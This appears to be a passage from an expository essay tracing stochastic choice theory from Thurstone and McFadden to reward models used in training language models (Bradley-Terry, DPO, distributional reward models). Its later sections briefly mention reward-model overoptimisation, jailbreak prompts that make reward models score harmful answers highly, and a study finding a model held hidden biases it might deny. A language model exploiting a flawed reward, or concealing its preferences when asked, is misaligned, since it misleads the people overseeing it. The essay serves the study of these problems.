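McFadden tested his method on the Bay Area Rapid Transit rail system (BART), then under construction around San Francisco. He recounts in Access Magazine that the official 1973 forecast was that BART would carry about 15 per cent of all trips to work. His team surveyed individual travellers before the line opened and predicted 6.3 per cent. The actual share in 1975 was 6.2 per cent. McFadden added that his team's forecast was partly right for the wrong reasons, since his models had overestimated both how far people would walk to a station and how many would still take the bus.

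Economists also had different reasons for choosing a distribution. Fechner's theory of errors and the good fit Thurstone found don't show how unobserved tastes are distributed across a population. McFadden gave the e terms the Gumbel distribution, which leads to Luce's formula, mainly because it made the calculations manageable. In 1976, he considered the computations impractical for normal terms with more than four options.

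The new meaning of e also affects how economists value an additional option. Suppose a second bus line opens that matches the first on every feature the analyst can measure, and that the e terms are independent Gumbel variables with a scale of 1. The average utility of the best available line then rises by ln 2, or about 0.69. If e stands for real but unobserved advantages, such as a stop nearer a particular traveller's house, passengers are better off by that amount on average. If e is only a momentary error in judging two identical services, they gain nothing. In either case, passengers are expected to divide equally between the lines.

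### Utility divided by noise

With Gumbel terms, the probability of choosing option 1 over option 2 is

P(1,2) = 1/(1 + e^−(V(1) − V(2))/s),

where s is the scale of the noise and is proportional to its standard deviation. Doubling every V and doubling s leaves the probability unchanged. Choices therefore reveal only V/s, never V or s separately.

Suppose two groups of commuters have the same tastes. For both, each extra minute of travel lowers utility by 0.05 and each extra dollar lowers it by 0.5. Driving is 30 minutes faster than the bus but costs $1 more, so its utility is higher by 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. The groups differ only in the scale of the unobserved influences on their choices, which is 1 in group A and 2 in group B.

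| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Noise scale | 1 | 2 |
| Share who drive | 73% | 62% |
| Estimated coefficient for a minute | −0.05 | −0.025 |
| Estimated coefficient for a dollar | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| Dollars per minute saved | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Standard software sets the noise scale to 1 for both groups, so the estimated coefficients for group B are half as large. An analyst who compared them directly would conclude that group B cares half as much about time and money, although the tastes are identical. The ratio of the time coefficient to the money coefficient is the same for both groups because the noise scale cancels out, so both would pay 10 cents to save a minute.

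Thurstone's unit changes when observers become less noisy with practice. Under McFadden's interpretation, the unit can change even if the people stay the same, because the noise includes whatever the analyst leaves out. Suppose an analyst assumes normal noise and leaves out how far each commuter lives from the bus stop. If this distance adds a variance of 3 to the utility difference and everything else unobserved adds 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 2. When a better survey records the distance, the standard deviation falls to 1 and the other coefficients double, because the model measures utility in units of that standard deviation.

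If analysts assume that two groups share the same tastes, they can estimate how much noisier one group's choices are than the other's, because every coefficient should then differ by the same factor. They cannot measure both tastes and noise from choices if both can differ freely. The same limitation applies to comparisons of hypothetical and real choices, since people may answer hypothetical questions less carefully.

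### Noise in risky choices

Expected utility theory assumes that people always make the same choice between the same gambles. Hey and Orme (1994), in *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data*, asked 80 people to choose one gamble from each of 100 pairs on two occasions, and about a quarter of the choices changed. They modelled each choice as depending on the difference in utility plus a normally distributed error, which is the same as Thurstone's Case V. Expected utility with this error described many participants about as well as more complicated theories did, and Hey and Orme suggested that economists should spend more time thinking about the noise in people's choices.

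Later evidence partly supported them. Ryan describes an experiment by Schmidt and Neugebauer in which 24 people faced the same 28 problems on three consecutive days. Most of the apparent violations of expected utility came from people who had also answered the same problem differently on different days. Other experiments suggest the opposite. In both cases, an economist who tests a theory of risk also tests an assumption about noise in people's choices.

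A fixed amount of noise has a strange consequence when people differ in their aversion to risk. Economists often give money x the utility

u(x) = x^(1−r)/(1 − r),

or ln x when r is 1. A higher r means greater aversion to risk. Consider a choice between $4 for certain and a gamble that pays $1 or $9 with equal probability. The sure amount at which the gamble is equally attractive falls steadily as r rises, so a more risk-averse person should choose the gamble less often. The table compares this with a logistic model in which the utility difference is multiplied by 5 for everyone. The last column uses an alternative that the economist Nathaniel Wilcox proposed.

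| r | Sure amount worth as much as the gamble | Utility of $4 minus expected utility of gamble | Gamble chosen, fixed noise | Gamble chosen, Wilcox's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $5.00 | −1.00 | 99.3% | 77.7% |
| 0.5 | $4.00 | 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 | $3.00 | 0.29 | 19.2% | 21.3% |
| 1.5 | $2.25 | 0.33 | 15.9% | 7.6% |
| 3 | $1.41 | 0.22 | 24.8% | 1.1% |
| 5 | $1.19 | 0.12 | 35.0% | 0.7% |

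With fixed noise, the probability of choosing the gamble falls as risk aversion r increases to about 1.5, and then rises. A person with r = 5 considers the gamble worth only $1.19, but the model predicts that this person will give up $4 for it more than a third of the time. Apesteguia and Ballester (2018) showed in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models* that this is a general problem for standard models of this kind. The same choice frequency can also correspond to two very different levels of risk aversion, which makes estimates ambiguous.

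The cause is the arbitrary unit of utility. With this formula, the utility curve has the same slope at $1 for every r, but for high r it flattens out almost immediately. The utilities of $1 and $9 differ by 8 when r is 0 and by only 0.25 when r is 5. As r rises, the utility differences shrink while the noise stays the same, so the predicted choices move closer to an even split. Entering the prizes in cents would also change the predictions, raising the predicted frequency of choosing the gamble from 18 per cent to almost 50 for r = 2. Thurstone avoided this problem by using the noise as his unit. The economists' formula adds a second unit, and nothing ensures that it means the same for two people with different values of r.

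In *Stochastically More Risk Averse*, Wilcox (2011) proposed a contextual utility model, which divides the utility difference by the utility range of the outcomes in view, u(best outcome) − u(worst outcome), before applying the link function. In the example, this range is u(9) − u(1). The last column of the table applies the model with a multiplier of 10, and the frequency now falls throughout. Changing dollars to cents no longer matters, because it changes the difference and the range by the same factor. Wilcox justified the adjustment by analogy with perception, where people judge differences relative to the range of stimuli they face.

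Apesteguia and Ballester preferred to put the randomness into r. In their model, a person draws a value of r for each choice and then chooses without error. In the example, the person takes the gamble whenever the drawn r is below 0.5. If r is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, this happens 31 per cent of the time when the average r is 1, and only 0.6 per cent of the time when the average is 3. Raising the average always makes the person less likely to take the gamble.

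People rarely choose an option that is obviously worse in every respect, but models based on utility differences can predict that they often will. Ryan describes this as a major limitation, and the random parameter model avoids it. For example, a gamble with a 51 per cent chance of $9, and otherwise $1, is clearly better than one with a 50 per cent chance of the same prizes. If r is 0, their expected utilities differ by only 0.08, and the fixed-noise model predicts that people will choose the worse gamble 40 per cent of the time. Wilcox's adjustment raises this to 47.5 per cent. In the random parameter model nobody chooses the worse gamble, because more money is better at every value of r. A single careless choice would contradict that prediction, so analysts usually add a small probability of error.

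Another economist, Pavlo Blavatskyy, kept the utility difference but changed what to divide it by. Blavatskyy divides by the difference in utility between two imaginary prospects, one that always pays the better of what the two options would pay and one that always pays the worse. If one option is at least as good as the other whatever happens, the two options are themselves these prospects, so the ratio is exactly 1, the highest possible value, however small the advantage.

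### Similar options

These repairs all abandon the assumption that one link function applies to the utility difference of every pair. Similarity between options is another reason to abandon it. Someone who cannot decide between a holiday in Rome and one in Paris chooses each half the time, but almost always takes the Paris holiday with an extra dollar over the same holiday without it. Strong stochastic transitivity then requires that they also choose Paris with the dollar over Rome almost every time, but an extra dollar hardly affects anyone's choice between the two cities.

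McFadden had already proposed a model that accommodates such cases. In it, people attach different weights to the features of an option. When two options share most of their features, differences in these weights affect both almost equally and cancel out, leaving little noise in the comparison. The model therefore avoids the error that Luce's axiom leads to with near-copies. In McFadden's example, people choose between a pony and two nearly identical bicycles, all equally popular in pairs. The model predicts that about half will still choose the pony, while Luce's formula predicts a third. McFadden concluded that no formula based only on average utilities could avoid this kind of error, which would include a version with normal noise.

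He and Natenzon (2023) studied a more general form for pairs, the moderate utility model:

P(a,b) = F[(u(a) − u(b))/d(a,b)].

Here d(a,b) measures how different the two options are. It is a distance that satisfies the triangle inequality, so going from a to c directly is never longer than going by way of b. Suppose Rome and plain Paris have the same utility, the dollar adds 0.02, Rome is at a distance of 1 from either Paris option, and the two Paris options are only 0.01 apart. With a normal link function, the person chooses Paris with the dollar over plain Paris 97.7 per cent of the time, but over Rome only 50.8 per cent of the time.

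He and Natenzon point out that Debreu's and Luce's models leave out such differences and impose strong transitivity. Their own model requires only moderate transitivity. If a beats b and b beats c at least half the time, then a must beat c more often than the less frequent of those two results, unless all three frequencies are equal. This is because the utility difference from a to c is the sum of the differences from a to b and from b to c, while the distance d(a,c) is at most the sum of the corresponding distances. The ratio of utility difference to distance for a and c is therefore at least as large as the smaller of the other two ratios. He and Natenzon also proved that data with moderate transitivity can always be represented by some utility scale and some distance.

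With this extra freedom, the choice frequencies still give the order of the options but no longer the distances between them in utility. Suppose a beats b in 75 per cent of choices, b beats c in 75 per cent, and a beats c in 91.1 per cent. Case V places b midway between a and c. The moderate utility model can also place b midway, but it fits the same frequencies equally well with the step from b to c twice as large as the step from a to b, if d(b,c) is twice d(a,b) and d(a,c) is one and a half times d(a,b).

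More information about the options can restore some of the lost precision. In a separate manuscript on product differentiation, He and Natenzon (2023) generalise Thurstone's normal model and relate it to the options' observable attributes, much as Fechner related judgments of weight to grams. They separate how much better one product is from how different the products are.

### Response times

Many models can produce the same choice frequencies. Tomasz Strzalecki's book *Stochastic Choice Theory* (2025) treats random utility, learning and models based on utility differences as alternative explanations of random choice. Economists have therefore looked for other evidence of what produces a choice, such as how long the choice takes.

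Even the direction of a preference can be uncertain if nobody knows the distribution of the noise. Suppose option x is worth 1 more than y to a person on 60 per cent of occasions and 3 less on the other 40 per cent. The person chooses x more often, but y is worth 0.6 more on average. This could not happen if the noise were symmetric, but choices between x and y cannot show whether it is.

Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021), in *Time Will Tell*, used the common finding that people decide faster when one option is much better than the other. They assumed that response time always falls as the utility difference on that occasion grows. In the example, the choices of y would be fast and the choices of x slow. Their theorem excludes such cases by requiring that, for every possible time limit, the person chooses x within that limit at least as often as y. The average utility of x is then at least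 as high as that of y.

When the condition holds, the proof pairs each choice of y with a choice of x that was at least as fast. By assumption, x's advantage in each pair is at least as large as y's, so the average difference across all pairs cannot favour y. The proof does not require any particular distribution of noise.

The theorem replaces an assumption about the shape of the noise with one about time, which an experimenter can check more easily. In most experiments, choices take longer when two options are close in value. But people may also be slow because one option has a longer description, or fast because they choose by habit. If such effects are stronger for one option than the other, the comparison of deadlines is misleading. The theorem also identifies only which option has the higher average utility. Using response times to measure how much higher requires further assumptions.

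### Noise in perceiving money

In *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, Khaw, Li and Woodford (2021) returned to the psychophysical meaning of noise, proposing that people perceive sums of money imprecisely, much as they perceive weights or lights. In their model, a sum X produces an internal impression that is normally distributed around log X, with the same standard deviation ν for every sum. The model combines Fechner's logarithm with Thurstone's constant dispersion, but uses them to describe the perception of an amount, not the satisfaction it gives. Unlike in Bernoulli's account, utility is proportional to money.

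People then make the best estimate they can, given the impression and the sums they usually encounter. A noisy impression that a sum is unusually large is more likely to be an overestimate, so the best estimate is closer to the typical amount than the impression is. In the model, this compresses ratios. When someone compares sums X and C, the typical perceived ratio is (X/C)^β, where β is between 0 and 1 and is smaller for people with noisier impressions.

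Participants chose between a sure amount C and a 58 per cent chance of a larger amount X. Someone who perceived the amounts exactly and cared only about average winnings would be indifferent when X/C was 1/0.58, or 1.72. With β = 0.8, the ratio must be 1.98 before the perceived ratio reaches 1.72. If the sure amount is $10, the person therefore demands a prize of $19.76 instead of $17.24, and looks averse to risk without disliking it. The probability of choosing the gamble is

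Φ[(log(X/C) − (1/β) log(1/0.58))/(ν√2)].

In the strong utility model, more noise only moves choices towards an even split. Here it also moves the point of indifference, so people who perceive amounts less precisely should also appear more averse to risk. The formula also implies that choices depend on the ratio of the two amounts, not their size, which is Weber's law for money. Khaw, Li and Woodford found approximately this pattern over a range of sure amounts. A strong utility model with utility proportional to money and constant noise instead predicts that doubling both amounts should make choices more consistent, because it doubles the utility difference.

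The theory could also explain why people turn down favourable bets for a few dollars. Under expected utility theory, a utility curve that bends enough to explain these refusals usually implies absurd caution about large sums. Imprecise perception avoids this implication because the caution comes from how people compare the options, not from the curve.

People can read a printed "$20" correctly and readily say that it is more than $19, so it is less obvious that they perceive it as imprecisely as a weight in the hand. Khaw, Li and Woodford suggest that people nevertheless use an approximate sense of magnitude when they choose between a sum and a chance of winning another. This restores a perceptual reason for the noise, but only for options with a quantity to perceive, so it would not explain why someone wavers between Paris and Rome.

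## What reward models kept and changed

Developers train AI systems to produce outputs that get high scores from a reward model, and they commonly use the Bradley-Terry model to fit those scores to people's choices. Their data differ from Thurstone's because annotators usually judge each pair of outputs only once. Developers also do more with the scale than Thurstone did, since they train the system to make its average score as high as possible.

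### Rewards from pairs of video clips

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used comparisons to train neural networks that controlled simulated robots and played Atari games. They wanted to teach tasks for which a reward is hard to write down. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of the system's behaviour and picked the better clip in each pair. They typically took three to five seconds per pair, and 700 comparisons were enough for a set of results on robot tasks.

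A second network gave a reward to every moment of a clip. If R(1) and R(2) are the total rewards of two clips, the model assumes that people prefer the first with probability

P(1,2) = e^R(1)/(e^R(1) + e^R(2)).

Christiano and colleagues cited Bradley and Terry for this formula and described it as a case of the Luce-Shepard choice rule, named partly for the psychologist Roger Shepard. The contractors saw only two clips at a time, so their choices could not test Luce's axiom. The formula also assumes that the rewards within a clip add up, as Thurstone assumed for birthday presents. Without that assumption, a judgment of a whole clip would not yield rewards for its separate moments.

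Urban had made his participants guess, but the contractors could call two clips equally good or say that they could not compare them. A tie counted as half a vote for each clip, and pairs they could not compare were left out.

Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, because human errors do not disappear even when one clip is far better. The predicted frequency is then 0.9 times the Bradley-Terry probability plus 0.05, so it can never exceed 95 per cent. This changes the distances:

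| Choice frequency | Distance with no random answers | Distance with 10 per cent random answers |
|---|---|---|
| 73% | 0.99 | 1.13 |
| 88% | 1.99 | 2.47 |
| 95% | 2.94 | infinite |

The order of the clips is the same in both columns, but the assumption about careless answers stretches the longer distances more.

### The log-sigmoid loss

For a language model, annotators typically compare two responses to the same prompt. Let u(c) be the score of the response they chose and u(r) the score of the one they rejected. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the average of

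loss = −log F(u(c) − u(r)),

where F is the logistic curve, also called the sigmoid. If the two scores are equal, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.31 if the chosen response scores 1 higher and to 0.05 if it scores 3 higher, and rises to 1.31 if it scores 1 lower.

When annotators judge the same pair many times, minimising this loss gives the same distance as the older method. Suppose they choose the first response with frequency p, and let d be its lead in score. The average loss is

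−p log F(d) − (1 − p) log(1 − F(d)).

The slope of the loss with respect to d is F(d) − p, which is zero when the predicted probability F(d) equals the observed frequency p. The loss is therefore smallest when d is the logarithm of the odds, log(p/(1 − p)).

The loss contains only the difference between two scores, so the zero is again arbitrary. If annotators only compare responses to the same prompt, the zero can also differ between prompts, so a score of 5 for an essay and 3 for a mathematical proof would not show that the essay is better. Christiano and colleagues rescaled their rewards to an average of zero and a fixed standard deviation, partly because the zero is arbitrary.

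A reward difference of 1 always means odds of about 2.7 to 1 that an annotator will prefer the higher-scoring response. The unit therefore depends on how consistent the annotators are, and Stevens's objection applies here too.

### Direct preference optimization

After fitting a reward model, developers usually train the language model with a penalty for moving too far from a reference model, which is an earlier version of it. The survey by Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, gives the standard objective, which is the average score minus β times a measure of how far the output probabilities have moved. If π₀(y) is the probability that the reference model produces response y, the best new probability is

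π(y) = π₀(y) × e^(u(y)/β)/Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. If β is 1 and the reference model produces every response equally often, this is Luce's formula for choosing from the full set of responses.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains the language model on the comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. It solves the equation above for the score:

u(y) = β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z.

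Both responses in a comparison have the same Z, so it cancels when we subtract their scores. The log-sigmoid loss of this difference then depends only on the probabilities of the two responses under the new model and the reference model. DPO therefore keeps the Bradley-Terry formula, including its assumption that each response has a single score.

The formula also shows how confusion among annotators can affect what the model does. Suppose only two responses are possible, the reference model produces them equally often, and annotators prefer the better one 73 per cent of the time. With β = 1, the optimal trained model produces the better response 73 per cent of the time. Halving β raises this to 88 per cent. If annotators found the pair harder to judge, the model would produce the better response less often, even if the difference in quality were the same.

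### How standard the formula remains

Raheja and Pochhi call reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) the canonical approach to aligning large language models. They compare seven training methods and list Bradley-Terry as the preference model for four, including standard RLHF and DPO. The other three use a squared margin, prospect theory or an odds ratio. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes the Bradley-Terry loss as a standard component of reward models that output a single number.

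The main alternative in that paper is a generative reward model, which writes a critique before giving its judgment. These models do not need a Bradley-Terry score, although some still produce a number for each response. Both works describe published research, which may differ from what the largest developers use in their newest systems.

### One judgment per pair

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that each response in a typical reward model dataset appears in only one comparison. A dataset with N responses therefore has only N/2 comparisons. By contrast, a public chatbot ranking they cite used 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models, so each model took part in over 26,000 on average.

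A pair judged only once has a choice frequency of 0 or 1, which the classical methods exclude because it implies an infinite distance. The log-sigmoid loss has the same problem, since it keeps falling as the chosen response's score rises further above the rejected one's. The distances stay finite mainly because one network scores all the responses, so changing its score for one response also changes its scores for similar ones.

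Suppose a dataset has 100 pairs where one response in each pair cites a source and the other does not, and annotators choose the one with the source in 73 pairs. If the network detects no other relevant difference, it will learn to add about 1 to the score of a response that cites a source. No annotator has judged any of these pairs twice. The 73 per cent is a frequency across a class of pairs, and the network's representation of the text determines which pairs belong to that class.

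The annotators might all agree that the source improves the answer in 73 of the pairs and clutters it in the other 27. A better network could learn to tell the two kinds of pair apart, and would then give the source a large positive effect in the first kind and a large negative effect in the second. The distance depends on what the network can detect, just as the noise in McFadden's models depends on what the analyst leaves out.

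Sun and colleagues proved that a neural network can recover the true reward, up to an added constant, from enough comparisons of this kind. Their theorem assumes that the true reward varies smoothly with a numerical representation of the text, and that disagreement between annotators follows a logistic curve with the same spread for every pair. It also requires that comparisons between responses of very different quality are not too common. Sparse comparisons can therefore be enough if the Bradley-Terry model is correct, but the theorem does not show that annotators' choices fit the model.

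Another training method, identity preference optimization, handles unanimous judgments by replacing the log-sigmoid loss with (d − 1)². A pair that annotators always judge the same way then has a best distance of 1 instead of infinity. For a pair with choice frequency p, the best distance is 2p − 1, so the method in effect replaces the logistic curve with a straight line. This can fail when distances are added across several pairs. For example, frequencies of 73 and 88 per cent give distances of 0.46 and 0.76, which add up to 1.22 and would correspond to an impossible choice frequency of 111 per cent.

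### Averaging the scores

Reinforcement learning compares policies, which are ways of producing outputs, by their average reward. This is valid on an interval scale, because changing the zero or the unit does not change which average is higher. But the averages depend on the distances between scores, so two scales that rank all outputs the same way can rank policies differently.

If annotators prefer response Y to X 73 per cent of the time, and Z to Y 88 per cent of the time, the Bradley-Terry model scores X, Y and Z at about 0, 1 and 3. A cautious policy that always produces Y then averages 1, while a bold one that produces X half the time and Z half the time averages 1.5, so training favours the bold policy.

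But perhaps Z and Y were just easier to compare. They might be two drafts of the same answer, with one small mistake corrected in Z, while X and Y differ in many ways. If the noise in comparing Z with Y is 0.4 times as large as in comparing Y with X, a true gap of 0.8 is enough to produce the 88 per cent.

| | X | Y | Z | Average of bold policy | Average of cautious policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
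| Bradley-Terry scores | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1.5 | 1 |
| True values if Z and Y are easier to compare | 0 | 1 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 1 |

The cautious policy is better on the true values. Always producing Z would be best on either scale, but a system may not be able to get the benefits of a bold style without its failures.

Comparing Z directly with X could reveal the mistake. The Bradley-Terry scores predict that annotators will prefer Z 95 per cent of the time, but the true values predict 86 per cent if the noise in this comparison is as large as for Y and X. This check is Thurstone's additive criterion, and a few hundred judgments of the pair would be enough to apply it. With one judgment per pair, developers can only look for such discrepancies across large groups of similar comparisons.

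The trained model still depends on the distances between scores, even with a penalty for leaving the reference model. If the reference model produces X, Y and Z equally often and β is 1, the Bradley-Terry scores lead to a model that produces them 4, 11 and 84 per cent of the time, while the true values lead to 10, 28 and 62 per cent.

### When the order is enough

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to rank responses correctly, because any transformation of the scores that preserves their order leaves the result of optimisation unchanged.

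Only the order of the scores matters in best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. If three responses score 0, 1 and 3, the third is picked, and it would still be picked if its score were 1.8. Only the order matters, too, when training has no penalty and the language model can learn any policy, because the best policy is then to produce the highest-scoring response to each prompt every time. Raheja and Pochhi call this preference collapse, because the model's responses lose their diversity and stop reflecting minority preferences. Developers add the penalty partly to avoid this, and the distances between scores then affect which policy is best.

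The policy example disproves the general claim, because changing Z's score from 3 to 1.8 keeps the three responses in the same order but reverses the order of the two policies.

Sun and colleagues tested their idea with a simpler reward model. They trained a classifier to predict from each response alone whether it had won its comparison, and used the classifier's log odds as the score. In more than 12,000 runs on six language models and two datasets, the classifier generally did better than the Bradley-Terry model, but it did worse when fewer than 10 per cent of the judgments were wrong.

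These experiments support the defence only for best-of-N sampling, the one use of the scores that Sun and colleagues tested. They did not test reinforcement learning because training a language model that way in every run would have taken too much computation. The annotators were also simulated. Existing reward models supplied the true scores, and a logistic curve determined how often the annotators made mistakes, so the noise had the same spread for every pair. Sun and colleagues measured success by how much the true score rose, which treats the distances between those scores as meaningful.

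Their theoretical guarantee is also weak when annotators make a realistic number of mistakes. It ensures that a reward model orders at least 70 per cent of pairs correctly only if the model agrees with the annotators on more than 99 per cent of comparisons. No model can do this if the annotators are wrong 5 per cent of the time, the lowest error rate in the experiments.

Even where only the ranking of outputs matters, the reward model must rank the outputs that training produces correctly. Raheja and Pochhi describe overoptimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising as the language model moves away from the reference model, while the true quality of its responses peaks and then falls. The high scores then go to outputs unlike those the annotators compared, which the reward model ranks wrongly. Christiano and colleagues reduced this problem by collecting new comparisons throughout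 training, so that contractors also judged the system's latest behaviour.

### Pooled annotators and the Borda count

Reward models usually pool the choices of many annotators, as Thurstone pooled those of his students. These choices can depend on things the model isn't given, such as who the annotator was. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the Bradley-Terry model then ranks outputs by their Borda count, which is an output's average probability of beating another output. The theorem assumes that annotators compare every pair equally often.

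The proof follows from setting the slope of the loss to zero. At the best scores, each output's predicted wins equal its actual wins, apart from a small correction that keeps the scores finite. An output's predicted wins rise with its score, so the output with more wins must have the higher score.

A consequence is that the order of two outputs can depend on what else is in the dataset. Suppose 60 per cent of annotators rank A above B above C, and the other 40 per cent rank B above C above A. If the dataset contains only A and B, A gets the higher score. Adding C gives these results:

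| Output | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B now gets the highest score, although 60 per cent of annotators still prefer A to B. That majority could restore A to first place by falsely claiming to prefer C to B, which would lower B's average to 40 per cent. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators may therefore have reason to misreport their preferences.

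Pooling also discards how strongly each person feels. In an example from the same paper, an AI assistant helps students apply to college, and most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose the information lowers each high-income user's utility by 1 unit and raises each low-income user's by 20. If 80 per cent of users have high incomes, including it raises average utility by 3.2 units. But only 20 per cent of users will choose the response that includes it, so the reward model scores that response 1.39 lower than the one without it.

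Siththaranjan and colleagues found that the scores rank outputs by average utility if the hidden influences are independent and have the same distribution for every output. This condition resembles Thurstone's Case V but does not require a normal curve. When it fails, no method that uses only comparisons can always recover the right order, even with unlimited data. Unequal dispersions can therefore distort the ranking as well as the distances, which further limits the defence that a reward model only has to rank well.

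### A spread for each output

Some researchers have replaced the assumption of equal dispersions. In the working notes *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Sun (2024) writes the loss with a separate dispersion for each response and points out that common practice sets them all to 1. He compares this practice to putting chess, Go and poker players on one rating scale, because some prompts are much harder to judge than others.

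Siththaranjan and colleagues trained networks that output a distribution of values for each response. One version gives a mean and a standard deviation, and its loss uses Thurstone's law with zero correlation, as in Case III. The other gives a probability for each of a fixed set of values, so the distribution can have more than one peak.

They tested both on a dataset in which annotators chose the more helpful and honest response in half the comparisons and the less harmful response in the other half. The networks were not given the criterion the annotators had used. The test used jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The jailbreak rate is the share of these prompts for which the reward model scored a harmful response above a safe one.

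| Reward model | Judgments used | Jailbreak rate | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed set of values | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed set of values, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

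The cautious versions rank each response by the 1st percentile of its distribution instead of its average. A response that is very helpful but also harmful has a wide distribution, so it ranks low. Learning the distribution without penalising spread left both new models with higher jailbreak rates than the single score. These results cover how the reward models rank responses, not how a chatbot trained on them behaves.

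The learned spreads did help to detect when a dataset mixed different questions. In the model with a mean and a spread, the text of the response accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in value when all the judgments concerned helpfulness, 77 per cent when they all concerned harmlessness, and 53 per cent when the dataset combined the two.

Giving each response its own spread lets a model represent ambiguity but not, in general, similarity. Suppose two formal answers are nearly identical, and so are two casual ones. Annotators easily compare the answers within each style, so all four spreads must be small. The model then predicts that a formal answer is just as easy to compare with a casual one, which may be false. To avoid this, a model would need correlations between responses or a distance like the one in He and Natenzon's model.

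### Graded judgments and response times

Other researchers have tried to get more information from each annotator. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* describes a model that gives each response a probability for every rating on a fixed scale. This is a random utility model, and the Bradley-Terry model is the special case in which the ratings are continuous and follow Gumbel distributions of the same shape.

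For some of the training data, the model also uses labels of good, normal or bad for each response. Comparisons alone can't show whether responses are good or bad, because two bad responses can differ by as much as two good ones. The labels give the scale an absolute position, as Thorndike's judgment of worthless writing did for compositions.

The 32-billion-parameter version of this model averaged 68.9 per cent on three benchmarks, compared with 64.3 per cent for a Bradley-Terry model. But the two were built on different language models, so the gap may not be due entirely to the loss. Adding the quality labels raised the average by only 0.3 to 1.0 percentage points across four model sizes. These benchmarks mainly test whether a model can pick the better response, so they do not show whether the distances between ratings are right.

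Those distances may also be unreliable. According to the same paper, the loss consistently pushes the ratings of chosen responses towards the top of the scale and those of rejected responses towards the bottom. If annotators judge each pair only once, they produce the same kind of data whether one response is slightly better or far better than the other.

Response times could add information, but Christiano and colleagues stored only the two clips and the judgment in their database. Even with the times, the economists' response-time theorem would show only which response has the higher average value, not how much higher it is.

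### Utilities fitted to language models' choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) also applied Thurstone's law to choices made by language models. They gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property, and had each model choose by answering "A" or "B". They asked about each pair several times, in both orders, then fitted a mean and a standard deviation to each outcome, assuming uncorrelated impressions. Unlike most data for reward models, each model's choices give a real frequency for each pair and come from a single judge.

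Larger models were more consistent. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle, and the fitted utilities predicted choices on new pairs more accurately. Mazeika and colleagues measured this accuracy using only which outcome in each pair was chosen more often, so the measure tests the order of the outcomes but not the distances between them.

Another of their experiments does test the distances. They asked the models to compare lotteries, such as a 50 per cent chance of each of two outcomes, and checked whether a lottery's fitted utility equalled the average utility of its outcomes. If the two outcomes have utilities of 0 and 2, the lottery should have a utility of 1. A scale with the right order but the wrong distances would generally fail this test. The error was smaller for more capable models, which is some evidence that distances based on choice frequencies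 can be averaged. But this evidence comes from language models' stated choices, and human annotators may be different.

Asking in both orders does not fully remove a bias towards one answer. Suppose one outcome is 0.5 units better, measured in standard deviations of the difference between impressions, and a bias adds 2 units to whichever option comes first. The model chooses the better outcome 99.4 per cent of the time when it comes first and 6.7 per cent when it comes second. The pooled frequency is 53 per cent, which gives a distance of only 0.08 instead of 0.5, so a strong bias can make a clear preference look like near-indifference.

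Mazeika and colleagues also used the utilities to calculate exchange rates. For each good, they fitted the curve

U(N) = a log N + b,

where N is the quantity, and found the amounts of two goods that had equal utility. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, about 10 lives in the United States had the same utility as 1 in Japan. They concluded that the model had morally concerning biases it might deny if asked directly.

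Equal utility means the model should choose each option half the time, so the exchange rate does not depend on the unit of the scale. But it depends heavily on a, which measures how much the number of lives affects the model's choices. If a is 0.5 for both countries and their b values differ by 1.15, the exchange rate is 10 to 1. If a is 0.25, the same difference in b gives 100 to 1. A large exchange rate can therefore arise because the model strongly prefers one country or because the number of lives hardly affects its choices.
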